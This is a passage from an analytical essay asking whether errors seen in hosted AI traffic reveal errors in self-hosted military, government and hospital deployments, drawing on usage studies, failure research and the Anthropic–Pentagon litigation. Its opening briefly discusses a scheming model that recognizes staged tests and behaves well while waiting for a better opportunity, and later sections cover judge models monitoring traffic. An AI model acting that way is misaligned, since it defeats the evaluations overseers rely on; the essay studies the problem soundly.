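Carlsmith also narrows the task by pointing out that an AI only has to behave safely on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, a point he repeats in a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* In self-hosted deployments, this helps the institution more than the developer. A hospital knows what its model can access, and it can remove a dangerous option, such as permission to alter prescriptions, without learning what the model would have done with it.

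Researchers could test whether behavior carries over by giving a model the same task with and without convincing signs that the outcome matters, but a capable model may recognize a staged situation. Leike's best guess is that such recognition has had only a minor effect on Anthropic's results, though Carlsmith doubts that staged temptations will reliably fool a system cleverer than its testers. An institution's stakes are real, so it could avoid this problem by counting failures in its live work and reporting the rate for each kind of task. The developer could then compare each rate with its hosted rate for the same kind of task. Matching rates would be good evidence against the milder version of the argument, but they would not rule out a schemer waiting for a better opportunity. To rule that out, researchers would also need some way to inspect the model's reasoning or internal workings.

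### The same slip with worse consequences

Hosted traffic could be a poor guide to harm even if all of these worries are unfounded and a model fails exactly as often on a classified network as in the consumer app. A model that sometimes reads 03/04 as 4 March when the writer meant 3 April will do little damage when summarising a travel blog, but the same mistake in a record of when a ship left port could lead investigators to the wrong crew.

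Khlaaf has made this point about military AI for years. She told Gizmodo that generative models have high error rates wherever an application demands precision, and that the stakes rise with "lethal targeting that impacts the life and death of individuals". Khlaaf and colleagues likewise see the most serious current risks in intelligence, surveillance and target selection, where a mistake can kill civilians or escalate a conflict. These arguments rest on how the models are used and on their known unreliability. Without measurements of how often language models err in military work, they support the claim about severity better than any particular claim about rates.

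The common-cause argument relies on the developer finding the defect, which depends partly on how severe its effects are in hosted use. The date error may occur thousands of times in hosted logs without anyone complaining, and a developer that knows about it may still give it low priority. A customer could test this by listing the errors that would hurt it most and asking the developer which of them it had already recorded and how urgent it had considered them.

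Engineers in other fields deal with severity by deciding in advance how often a system may fail. Khlaaf and Myers West give the example of *safety integrity levels*, which set the tolerable chance that a protective system, such as an emergency shutdown, fails when needed. The last column of the table applies the rule of three to the upper end of each range.

| Safety integrity level | Tolerable chance of failure when needed | Trials without a failure needed to show the rate is below the upper end |
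|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 30,000 |

A model that drafts summaries differs from an emergency shutdown system, and nobody has settled which level, if any, should apply to it. Still, an institution with enough staff to check the answers could run 3,000 trials on its own kind of work.

The usual reply to both the severity argument and the context argument is that the people who run high-stakes systems test them first. Under existing military practice, testers are supposed to verify that a system meets its safety specification and validate that it serves its purpose in the environment where people will use it. On this view, hosted traffic doesn't have to reveal the failures because the operator will look for them.

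Khlaaf doubts that the operators are doing this testing. Commenting on four Pentagon contracts for frontier AI, she told DefenseScoop that the contracts were awarded too quickly for proper testing, and that the Pentagon had cut its operational testing office in half. She thought the commercial models would probably fall short of the usual thresholds for critical military work. She accepted that purely experimental projects might not need such tests, but the Pentagon had announced these contracts as addressing critical national security challenges. In September 2026 the AI Now Institute was still publicizing her view that military AI is far less reliable than its marketing suggests.

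Her evidence shows that the Pentagon was in a hurry and had less capacity to test, but not that the models went untested. Results from a classified test might never become public. Khlaaf and Myers West observe that corporate secrecy covers the developer's side and military classification covers how the models are used, so outsiders can check neither. An auditor with a security clearance could resolve much of this by reading the test plans and counting how many realistic trials the testers ran and how many failures they found.

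Some people would also judge the models against human performance, since analysts and doctors make mistakes too. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a threshold because AI systems fail in ways that are distinctly and unpredictably different from human failures. This difference matters even when a person has to approve everything the model produces. A supervisor who has spent twenty years catching tired colleagues' errors may not be watching for a fluent paragraph about a meeting that never took place. An institution can measure whether review makes such errors harmless by planting known examples in the model's drafts and counting how many its reviewers catch.

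## What hosted traffic contains and what goes unnoticed in it

Anthropic and OpenAI regularly publish summaries of how people use their models, which help show whether high-stakes tasks are common enough in hosted traffic for a developer to learn from them. It is harder to establish whether anyone notices when a model gets such a task wrong, and the best evidence comes from outside the companies.

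### What agents do on Anthropic's API

An *agent* is a model with tools that let it act. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API. Each tool call is a single action, such as editing a file or looking up a record. Claude read each call in context and scored it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant that a mistake would have no consequences, and a 10 meant that it could do substantial harm. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores within each group.

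Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way.

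Most calls scored low for risk. Among Anthropic's examples, the group with the highest average risk (6.0) was attempts to plant hidden code that steals passwords for other software. Other examples were moving containers of metallic sodium in a laboratory (4.8) and retrieving patients' medical records (4.4). Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest groups were tests, and it can't tell whether a financial trade that Claude ordered took place. Some of the traffic that looks most dangerous may therefore have had no real consequences.

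The figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's labels, Claude was nearly always right when it labeled a call as involving no human, but it sometimes labeled a call as involving a human when none was involved. Involvement also fell with task complexity, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

Anthropic cannot reliably link separate API requests into a session, so the researchers judged each action by itself and could have missed a cumulative problem like the one OpenAI found with its long-running model. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent, but people use that product overwhelmingly for software. Anthropic also can't see the rest of a customer's system, where a person may later check the work of an agent that seems to act alone.

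The sampling favors agents that take many steps. A coding agent that edits files 200 times counts 200 times, while an agent that makes one decision about a loan may count once. Software's share of the sample therefore overstates its share of deployments. For privacy, Anthropic also left out groups of tasks that only a few customers perform, so a specialized use at one or two institutions would not appear in the published results even if the company had records of it.

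### What the usage studies count

Anthropic (2026) also looked at ordinary conversations in the June edition of its Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use Claude. In the chat app and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general work, personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% on weekends. Emotional support, medical questions and investment advice were more common on weekends, while business correspondence and slide decks were less common. The day before the US tax deadline in April, tax-related requests were eight times as common as on an average day in May. The shares a developer would use for reweighting therefore depend on when it takes its sample.

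ChatGPT's consumer traffic has moved away from work. Robert Hart reported in The Verge that 73% of messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. The work share kept falling until December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026), citing OpenAI's analysis of 100,000 conversations. *What ChatGPT Users Want* summarizes an earlier study of 1.58 million messages, in which practical guidance and writing each made up about 28% of messages and requests for information made up 21%.

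The published figures include much less about medicine, law, finance and government, and none of these studies gives comparable shares for all four. Some absolute numbers are available for medicine. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* reported between 1.6 and 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance. In late 2025, more than 580,000 healthcare messages a week came from parts of the US more than half an hour's drive from a general hospital.

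For law, OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* gives only growth. Weekly Codex users in legal roles at OpenAI's enterprise customers rose 108-fold from February 2026, but without the starting number, this could mean a few thousand people or many more. TechInformed reported that finance and accounting staff used ChatGPT Enterprise for financial and tax tasks. OpenAI's ranking of industries by AI use covers eight sectors, including health care and finance, but not government.

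Each study also excludes some customers. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers ChatGPT accounts that individuals usually manage, and OpenAI says the data probably underrepresents business and technical use. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) also excludes education products.

| Study | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on agents | Tool calls on the public API, and Claude Code sessions | Tasks that only a few customers perform |
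| Anthropic, June index | Chat, Cowork, Claude Code and API requests sent directly to Anthropic | Requests that reach Claude through another company's cloud |
| OpenAI, on individual use | Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts | Enterprise and education accounts, and Codex |
| OpenAI, on enterprise use | Enterprise customers | Individual accounts |

The excluded business use is large. OpenAI (2025) reported more than 7 million workplace seats and about an eightfold increase in weekly ChatGPT Enterprise messages over a year. A customer missing from a study of consumer accounts may still be in OpenAI's logs, but a self-hosted customer is in neither the study nor the logs.

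The shares also depend on how accurately software sorts the conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) examined conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and checked its automatic labels against hand-labelled examples. The labels for work, coursework and personal use were reliable, but only 35% of the conversations labelled as expressing views or feelings without asking for anything belonged in that category.

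This sort of error is worst for rare topics. Suppose 0.1% of conversations contain legal work, and a classifier finds all of them but also mislabels 1% of the rest as legal. It would report a legal share of about 1.1%, and about ten in eleven of the conversations it labelled legal would contain no legal work.

### Small shares of a very large flow

The best observational argument for learning from hosted traffic is its size. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) cites an estimate that ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. Daily volume is probably higher now, since OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT.

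If 27% of those 2.6 billion daily messages concerned work, there were about 700 million work messages a day. Messages about health insurance, at up to 1.9 million a week, were about 0.01% of all messages. A usage study of 100,000 messages would contain about ten of them and might not mention the topic. A developer that searched its full logs could find more than 200,000 a day.

The last column of the table applies the rule of three to one day of messages on each kind of task, assuming the developer checks them all and finds no failures.

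| Share of all messages | Messages a day | Failure rates that a clean day rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 27% (work in June 2025) | 700 million | Above about 1 in 230 million |
| 1% | 26 million | Above about 1 in 9 million |
| 0.01% (roughly health insurance) | 260,000 | Above about 1 in 87,000 |
| 0.0001% | 2,600 | Above about 1 in 870 |

Even a task that accounts for one message in a million would come up 2,600 times a day. The traffic is also varied. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic counted over 3,000 work tasks in Claude's chat app. The ten most common made up 24% of conversations, and The Decoder reported that their share fell to 19% in February.

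The same reasoning applies to agents. In the sample of API calls, 0.8%, or about 8,000, were apparently irreversible actions. Anthropic does not say how many calls it handles in total, but at the same rate, every additional million would include about 8,000 more. If a model tends to send emails before anyone has approved them, Anthropic has many chances to notice.

So a self-hosted use would have to be quite unusual for hosted traffic to contain nothing like it. But similar hosted examples may not reveal the same failures. A patient might ask ChatGPT whether her insurer will pay for a scan, while a hospital might use a model to prepare thousands of insurance claims. The model might invent a coverage rule in either case, but only the hospital would discover that it misreads the hospital's billing codes. Anthropic's API traffic may be a better guide than consumer chats because it includes businesses'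 own systems, such as those that retrieve patient records.

The table also assumes that someone recognizes every failure.

### Failures that users do not mention

Potts and Sudhof studied how often users give any sign that something has gone wrong, using WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, mostly with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations without identifying details. From the English conversations, Potts and Sudhof removed immediate refusals, sexual content and attempts to make the model break its rules, then drew 100,000 at random.

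Three recent models tagged each turn of a conversation with signals, such as the user expressing frustration or the AI quietly failing to do what the user had asked. Claude Opus 4.6 then read only a short report of the tags, not the conversation, and decided whether the AI had failed and whether the user had given any sign of the failure.

It found failures in 63% of the conversations. The user gave an overt sign of the problem in only 12% of those. Another 9% were mixed, and the remaining 79% were what Potts and Sudhof call *invisible failures*. They sorted these into eight types, of which three were by far the most common:

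- In a *walkaway*, the user abruptly leaves after the AI has failed.
- In a *silent mismatch*, the AI addresses a different goal from the user's, but its answer is plausible enough that the user doesn't object.
- In a *confidence trap*, the AI gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it.

A confidence trap is the most worrying of these for high-stakes work, because the user leaves believing something false. Potts and Sudhof note that the AI often supports these false answers with real-sounding sources and precise details.

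The 79% invisible share needs some caution. In 63% of the sampled conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no later message in which to complain. Among longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%. The labels are uncertain too. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of cases when they worked from the tags, but they were reading the same report, which makes agreement easier. When they read the conversations directly, they agreed on 86%. Agreement between two models doesn't show that human experts would reach the same verdicts.

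Even the lower figure would double the rule-of-three bound for a developer that relies on complaints. If complaints reveal only 12% of failures, as in the full sample, the bound rises from 3/n to about 25/n.

To see whether newer models still fail in this way, Potts and Sudhof had four of them answer the prompts from 2,000 of the single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were invisible, and the same three types were still the most common. But the users had written their prompts two years earlier and never saw the new answers, so they could not have objected to them. The drop in the failure rate is therefore more informative than the share of failures that stayed invisible.

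Some of the drop may come from the method. Opus 4.6 was much more capable than the models behind the original conversations, and Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that this helped it detect those models' failures. It had no such advantage over the newer models, one of which was Opus 4.6 itself. A judge that makes the same factual error as the model it is judging will count the answer as correct. Developers face this problem whenever they use their best model to monitor its own traffic.

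The study does show that invisible failures can be found. Users had said nothing about most of them, but the researchers could search for them because the conversations were recorded. A developer can search its hosted logs in the same way, and search them again when it has a better judge model. An institution with a self-hosted model can do this only if it keeps logs and has a capable model to search them.

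### Failures that only the user can recognize

Sometimes even a complete transcript doesn't show that a conversation failed, because the user knows something that the reader doesn't. Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (*MonitrLLM*, 2026) tested a browser extension that lets people submit a ChatGPT conversation along with what they wanted from it, how it went and a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5. Over two weeks, 26 students at one US university submitted 206 reports, of which 194, from 25 students, had usable transcripts. The researchers counted a failure only where the student's note or rating showed that the conversation hadn't met their goal.

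Failures appeared in 45 of the 194 conversations, or about 23%. The most common was ChatGPT misunderstanding the request, which happened in 15. In 11, the student was dissatisfied for no identifiable reason; in 10, repeated attempts led nowhere; and in 7, the student noticed a factual error or made-up information. The remaining two were a refusal and a failure to supply proper sources.

The average rating was 4.19 out of 5, and conversations with a failure averaged 3.02. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4, but noted that about 10% of ChatGPT's information was inaccurate. The researchers found nothing in the transcript that marked it as a failure. Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for single exchanges, so a developer would have been wrong to treat long conversations as a sign of success.

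This study is very small, and the students chose which conversations to submit. The researchers asked for ones worth reflecting on, good or bad, and told students to leave out anything sensitive, so the failure rate could be higher or lower than in the students' ordinary use. Even if the sample were random, 45 failures in 194 would be compatible with a true rate of roughly 17% to 29%, and the range should be wider because each student contributed several conversations. None of the 16 conversations about careers and work failed, but by the rule of three, that excludes only failure rates above about 19%.

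The students could also report only what they noticed, so Ojewale and colleagues treat the seven factual errors as a minimum. User reports miss errors the user believes, and transcript reviews miss errors that only the user could recognize. Neither study used both methods, so we don't know how many failures both methods would miss. The 23% and the 63% in WildChat can't be compared directly because they come from different models, users and definitions of failure.

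Public complaints are another possible source, since people can complain about a model wherever it runs. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) analyzed 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven families of chatbots. Users most often complained that a chatbot was inaccurate or unreliable. But the researchers collected top-ranking posts, which favor problems that many readers recognize. Some users also can't complain publicly, such as an intelligence analyst working on a classified report.

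### Where users are most likely to notice

People notice more failures in some fields than in others. In WildChat, Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. Programmers can run the code, see that it doesn't work and tell the chatbot so. Anthropic can also see when Claude Code users interrupt the agent while it works. New users did so in about 5% of turns and experienced ones in about 9%. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%).

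Agents are also most active in software, so Anthropic's traffic is heaviest in the field where its users are best placed to catch mistakes. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. Potts and Sudhof suggest worrying about fields with few visible failures, because users there may be unable to spot the mistakes. A million health-insurance conversations with few complaints may therefore be weaker evidence about how often AI fails than a much smaller number of coding sessions.

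An institution's staff may notice errors that the public would miss. A doctor who knows her patient will probably see that a summary lists the wrong drug, but a patient who asks a model about the same drug at home may have no reason to doubt a wrong answer. If the hospital hosts the model itself, the developer hears about the doctor's correction only if somebody there reports it.

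## What is known about classified, sovereign and regulated uses

A lawsuit has made public how a developer learns of errors in a model it cannot observe. Anthropic had refused to let the US Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might compromise national-security systems. Anthropic sued, and in the filings its staff and government officials described what the company could do with, and know about, the copies of Claude on military networks.

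### How Anthropic hears about errors

The military gets Claude through other companies. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a defense software company, and the Defense Department added Claude Gov in March 2025. Delivered copies of the model do not change. Anthropic cannot patch them like ordinary software, so it has to train a new model and deliver it as a replacement.

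According to an August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department and the cloud companies that host Claude run their own tests before a new version goes into use. Testers write prompts that imitate real work, then compare the answers with model baselines and with people's answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, but it responds when the department sends feedback or makes a request. The department therefore probably has a measure of how Claude performs on military tasks, which Anthropic lacks, but it does not appear to have published one.

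Anthropic said that, apart from the dispute over usage restrictions, it had "only ever received positive feedback" from its government customers about Claude's performance. Anthropic had an interest in saying this, but the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The feedback is still weak evidence of a low error rate, because users in the WildChat study gave an overt sign of only 12% of failures, and an analyst with a classified complaint has more trouble passing it on than a member of the public does. The only model failure that features in the case is the CDC's trouble with refused prompts. Users notice a refusal at once, but they can easily miss an invented detail in a long summary.

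Anthropic nevertheless used what it knew of Claude from training, tests and visible use to predict how the model would perform in a military use the company had never observed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He wrote that the limits he proposed came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Inferring that known weaknesses will carry over to a new use is safer than inferring from a clean record elsewhere that a model is ready for it.

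Anthropic won the California case on 27 August, but on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) upheld a separate supply chain risk designation in a second lawsuit, by two votes to one. The majority read the statute behind that designation as requiring no hostile intent. By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought the model's training could itself constrain military operations, even if Anthropic could not alter the model afterwards, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

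Part of the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). This appears to be the CDC episode, which involved the commercial model. If so, the government was citing a failure of the commercial model as a reason to expect refusals during a military operation. The court had to decide only whether that worry was reasonable. The episode is poor evidence of how often Claude Gov would refuse, because Anthropic had built Claude Gov to refuse less.

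The case is not over. In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) (*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

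### OpenAI's view into classified work

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day of Trump's order. It rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring of citizens. OpenAI says it runs and updates classifiers to check for itself whether anyone breaks these limits. It also says it will not supply models without safety training or install any models on edge devices (hardware in the field, such as drones).

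If OpenAI keeps to this, its classified model should be closer to the one it observes in ChatGPT than Claude Gov is to the ordinary Claude. The classifiers would also show OpenAI some of what users ask for. But a classifier that looks for surveillance of Americans isn't designed to flag a mistranslated phone call. To find that error, someone with a clearance would have to compare the translation with the recording. OpenAI says its cleared researchers will help improve the systems over time, which suggests they will learn something from the traffic. It has not said whether they may use what they learn on a classified network to correct the models that everyone else uses.

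Anthropic's leaders doubted that the arrangement would work. A press article in the court record purports to reproduce an internal memo in which Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". Amodei led a rival company that had just lost the customer, and the memo does not establish how well the classifiers work.

The contract also excludes some sensitive work. OpenAI's models may not take over high-stakes decisions for which existing law or policy requires a person's approval, so the protection depends on those rules. The department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

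### New models on the same networks

For a time, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their technology on its secret and top-secret networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (Republic World, *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*). Harris and Cho's briefing, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, counts eight companies. The public accounts do not specify what each company can see of its model's use.

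Newer companies said the military now took less than three months to bring them onto these networks, down from 18 months or longer. Under a strategy from January, the department is also supposed to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, welcome the removal of old obstacles but argue that the department has not added enough evaluators, lawyers or testing facilities to keep up. Their argument matters more for self-hosted models than for hosted ones, because the customer's tests may be the only systematic check on a self-hosted model's work.

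The move away from Claude took longer than officials first suggested. On 10 September Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other models. He said everything on Maven, the military's main targeting and intelligence platform, had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people told the BBC that Claude had still been in use the week before, inside Maven and in operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Both accounts could be true if the new models ran alongside Claude for some months, though nobody has said that they did. Three weeks later it was still unclear whether the department had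 found an adequate replacement, according to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026).

Each replacement also makes earlier experience less useful. Ferrell and Ferrell allowed a service record to count only for clearly similar versions of a program, so by their standard Claude's record would not count for ChatGPT. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* describes how operators learn by trial and error which of a model's answers need checking. In that article, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its successor made different ones. Having several vendors could also help, since the department can give two models the same task and have a person examine the cases where they disagree.

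### Office work on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon says more than 1.3 million department personnel used it in its first five months. That figure includes anyone who tried the platform once and doesn't measure how many requests they sent.

Two officials who spoke anonymously to Vincent described using GenAI.mil. One had told their team to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The other was less impressed, saying that it offered no API access, no way to build agents and no connection to an email inbox. With a paid Claude subscription at home, this official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems.

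The time saving is one person's impression, but the missing features are easier to report accurately. Their absence suggests this use is less autonomous than much commercial use. In Anthropic's sample of API calls, about 27% appeared to involve no person, and an agent there might edit files or send emails for hours. A GenAI.mil user with only a chat window has to read the reply and decide what to do with it. However, the official's account may not hold for everyone. A photograph published with the article shows members of the GenAI.mil task force training sailors to build AI agents at Pearl Harbor in July.

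For ordinary office work of this kind, hosted traffic should be a fairly good guide to failures. Consumers and businesses constantly ask chatbots to draft letters and summarize documents, so the developer has seen many similar requests. It has seen fewer military evaluation forms, and the models on GenAI.mil are versions tuned for government. Those differences could change how often the models fail, but the developer has probably seen the same kinds of errors before.

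Official restrictions do not cover what people do on their own. According to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*, an Accenture contractor allegedly connected a personal Claude Code agent to a Pentagon system on an unclassified network, a claim Accenture calls meritless. Traffic from such a personal account would normally pass through Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic might see more of the unauthorized use than of the authorized use. This could not easily happen on the military's secret and top-secret networks, which are air-gapped.

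### Intelligence and targets in Maven

The Maven Smart System is a command platform that Palantir owns and licenses to the US military and some allies. It combines data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web, and uses language models, among other tools, to turn this material into recommendations. Analysts use it to look through satellite images and drone footage. Sources told the BBC that this data then went to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible military targets, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*. Maven also helped staff prepare one-page briefs for their superiors.

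The best-known numbers come from the US campaign against Iran. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days. These figures show how heavily the military relied on Maven, but they do not separate Claude's contribution from Maven's other tools, such as software that recognizes objects in images. They also do not show how many of the suggested targets were wrong.

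Kahn's description of Claude on classified networks in March 2026 is less alarming than the number of targets alone. She said it worked more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. It sat on top of existing software, appeared only in certain places, and had no connection to "effectors", the military's term for systems that can produce a physical effect, such as firing a weapon. Kahn has inside knowledge of the Pentagon, but she was speaking as an outside researcher and describing one model at one time. Several other companies have since joined the same networks.

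Her account weakens one argument for distrusting hosted traffic, which is that classified models must run far more autonomously than commercial ones and so will fail in ways no chat user would see. A model that answers questions about documents can misread, omit or invent things, as consumer chatbots do every day. Her account has less bearing on Khlaaf's objection, which concerns how much harm an error does, because a model with no connection to a weapon can still put the wrong building on a target list.

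The protection human review gives depends on the number of reviewers and the time they have. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If 50 qualified people were reviewing at any moment, each target would get a little over an hour of one person's attention. With five reviewers, it would get about seven minutes. The real number is not public, and it is unclear whether reviewers went back to the original images or mostly read the software's descriptions of them. An investigator with access could count how often reviewers rejected a suggested target and check a sample of those they approved.

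### A version that refuses less

The model on a classified network may also differ from the one the public uses. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) announced models that "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Anthropic said they were also more proficient with intelligence and defense documents, languages and dialects important to national security, and cybersecurity data. It said it built them using feedback from government customers and gave them the same safety testing as its other models. It published no failure rates and did not explain how it had changed the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether it adjusted them lightly or retrained them extensively. Experiments are needed to show how such changes can affect a model's other behavior.

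Claude Gov's lower refusal rate limits what hosted traffic can reveal. Suppose a member of the public pastes what looks like a secret document into the Claude app and asks for a summary, and Claude declines. The developer's log then contains a refusal but no summary to check. Claude Gov might accept the same request and make a mistake in the summary. Hosted traffic would therefore overstate refusals on such documents and provide almost no evidence about errors in the answers. Reweighting cannot fix this, because hosted requests of this kind rarely get an answer.

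Claude Gov also had fewer safeguards. The commercial product can block some harmful requests as they arrive, while the monitor on Claude Gov cannot intervene. The department's usage policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, which Anthropic restricts for ordinary customers. A filter may block a hosted user who tries the same work, so failures that follow a successful request may never occur in hosted use.

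### Civilian government

Much government use is outside the military, and developers can see some of it. Anthropic counts about 500 federal, state and local organizations in the United States that use Claude, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. Under an agreement announced on 27 October, agencies can buy Claude directly from Anthropic, from resellers or, increasingly, through the large cloud platforms. How much a developer can see probably depends more on the purchase route than on the customer. Anthropic may have records it can study, subject to contract, when an agency sends requests to its own API, but it has none when the agency uses Amazon Bedrock.

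Anthropic says weekly users of Claude for Government, a product for sensitive but unclassified work, have grown about eightfold since February 2026. Its examples include a state team that used Claude to respond to a ransomware attack and a trial with 34 software developers at ten Utah state agencies, in which 71% of the developers reported saving at least 20 hours. Nobody has independently verified these figures. If software is a large part of the work, Anthropic's usual traffic should be informative about it, because its agents are used most for software and users notice mistakes there soonest. However, Anthropic chose these examples as success stories, and they don't show what share of use goes to tasks such as deciding benefit claims.

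### Hospitals, banks and European governments

Chinese hospitals are the clearest large example of open-weight models in regulated work. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the parameters of its R1 model in January 2025, and hospitals began installing it on their own servers within weeks. Press reports that spring put the number of hospitals using it in the hundreds. Hospitals described using it to draft medical records, interpret test results and suggest diagnoses to doctors. DeepSeek sees none of this traffic unless a hospital shares it.

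A hospital system labelled "DeepSeek" may not run the same model as DeepSeek's own app. Along with R1, the company released several smaller models, which it made by training versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on R1's answers. These need far less hardware, which makes them attractive to hospitals with modest budgets. But their parameters differ from R1's, so an error that users of the app discover may or may not appear in them. The argument that the same parameters will have the same faults wherever they are used therefore doesn't apply to a hospital running one of these smaller models, even if the hospital hasn't modified it.

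Unlike an intelligence agency, a hospital can publish what it finds. It could remove patients' details from a few thousand records drafted by the model, have doctors mark the errors, and report an error rate for each kind of record. A developer could then compare those rates with the error rate for medical questions in its own app.

Banks and European governments have mostly announced plans. HSBC said in December 2025 that it would host models from the French developer Mistral on its own systems, for work including financial analysis and translation. France's armed forces ministry announced in January 2026 that it would use Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. Arrangements like the ministry's are often called *sovereign*, meaning that a state keeps the data and the machines under its own jurisdiction. The announcements make clear who controls the servers, but they include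 little information about the volume of use and none about error rates. A customer with a support contract may well describe problems to Mistral, so Mistral could learn more about them than the developer of a freely downloaded model would.

The table lists what is publicly known about each use.

| Use | Tasks | Autonomy | Model version | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil | Unclassified office work | Chat only, by one official's account in September 2026; some staff had training in building agents | Versions tuned for government; details unknown | Unknown |
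| Maven with Claude, until about October 2026 | Sorting intelligence, helping to identify and rank targets | Like a chatbot, with no link to weapons, as of March 2026; time spent on human review unknown | Claude Gov on partner platforms; exact versions in Maven unknown | No prompts or replies, only what the customer reports |
| Maven with newer models | Probably the same | Unknown | ChatGPT and Grok; alterations unknown | Unknown |
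| OpenAI's classified cloud service | All lawful purposes, with stated exceptions; actual mix unknown | A person must approve where existing rules require it; practice unknown | Safety-trained models; versions unknown | Results of its own classifiers; how much text cleared staff read is unknown |
| US civilian agencies using Claude | Software and security work among the published examples; full mix unknown | Unknown | Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government or the API | Depends on the purchase route and the contract |
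| Chinese hospitals with DeepSeek | Medical records, test results, suggested diagnoses | Advice to doctors, by the hospitals' accounts; practice unknown | R1 or smaller relatives; local changes mostly unknown | Nothing, unless the hospital shares it |
| HSBC with Mistral | Financial analysis, translation | Unknown | Mistral's commercial models; alterations unknown | Probably only what the bank reports |
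| French armed forces with Mistral | Unknown in detail | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

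## Tests that forecast failures from real conversations

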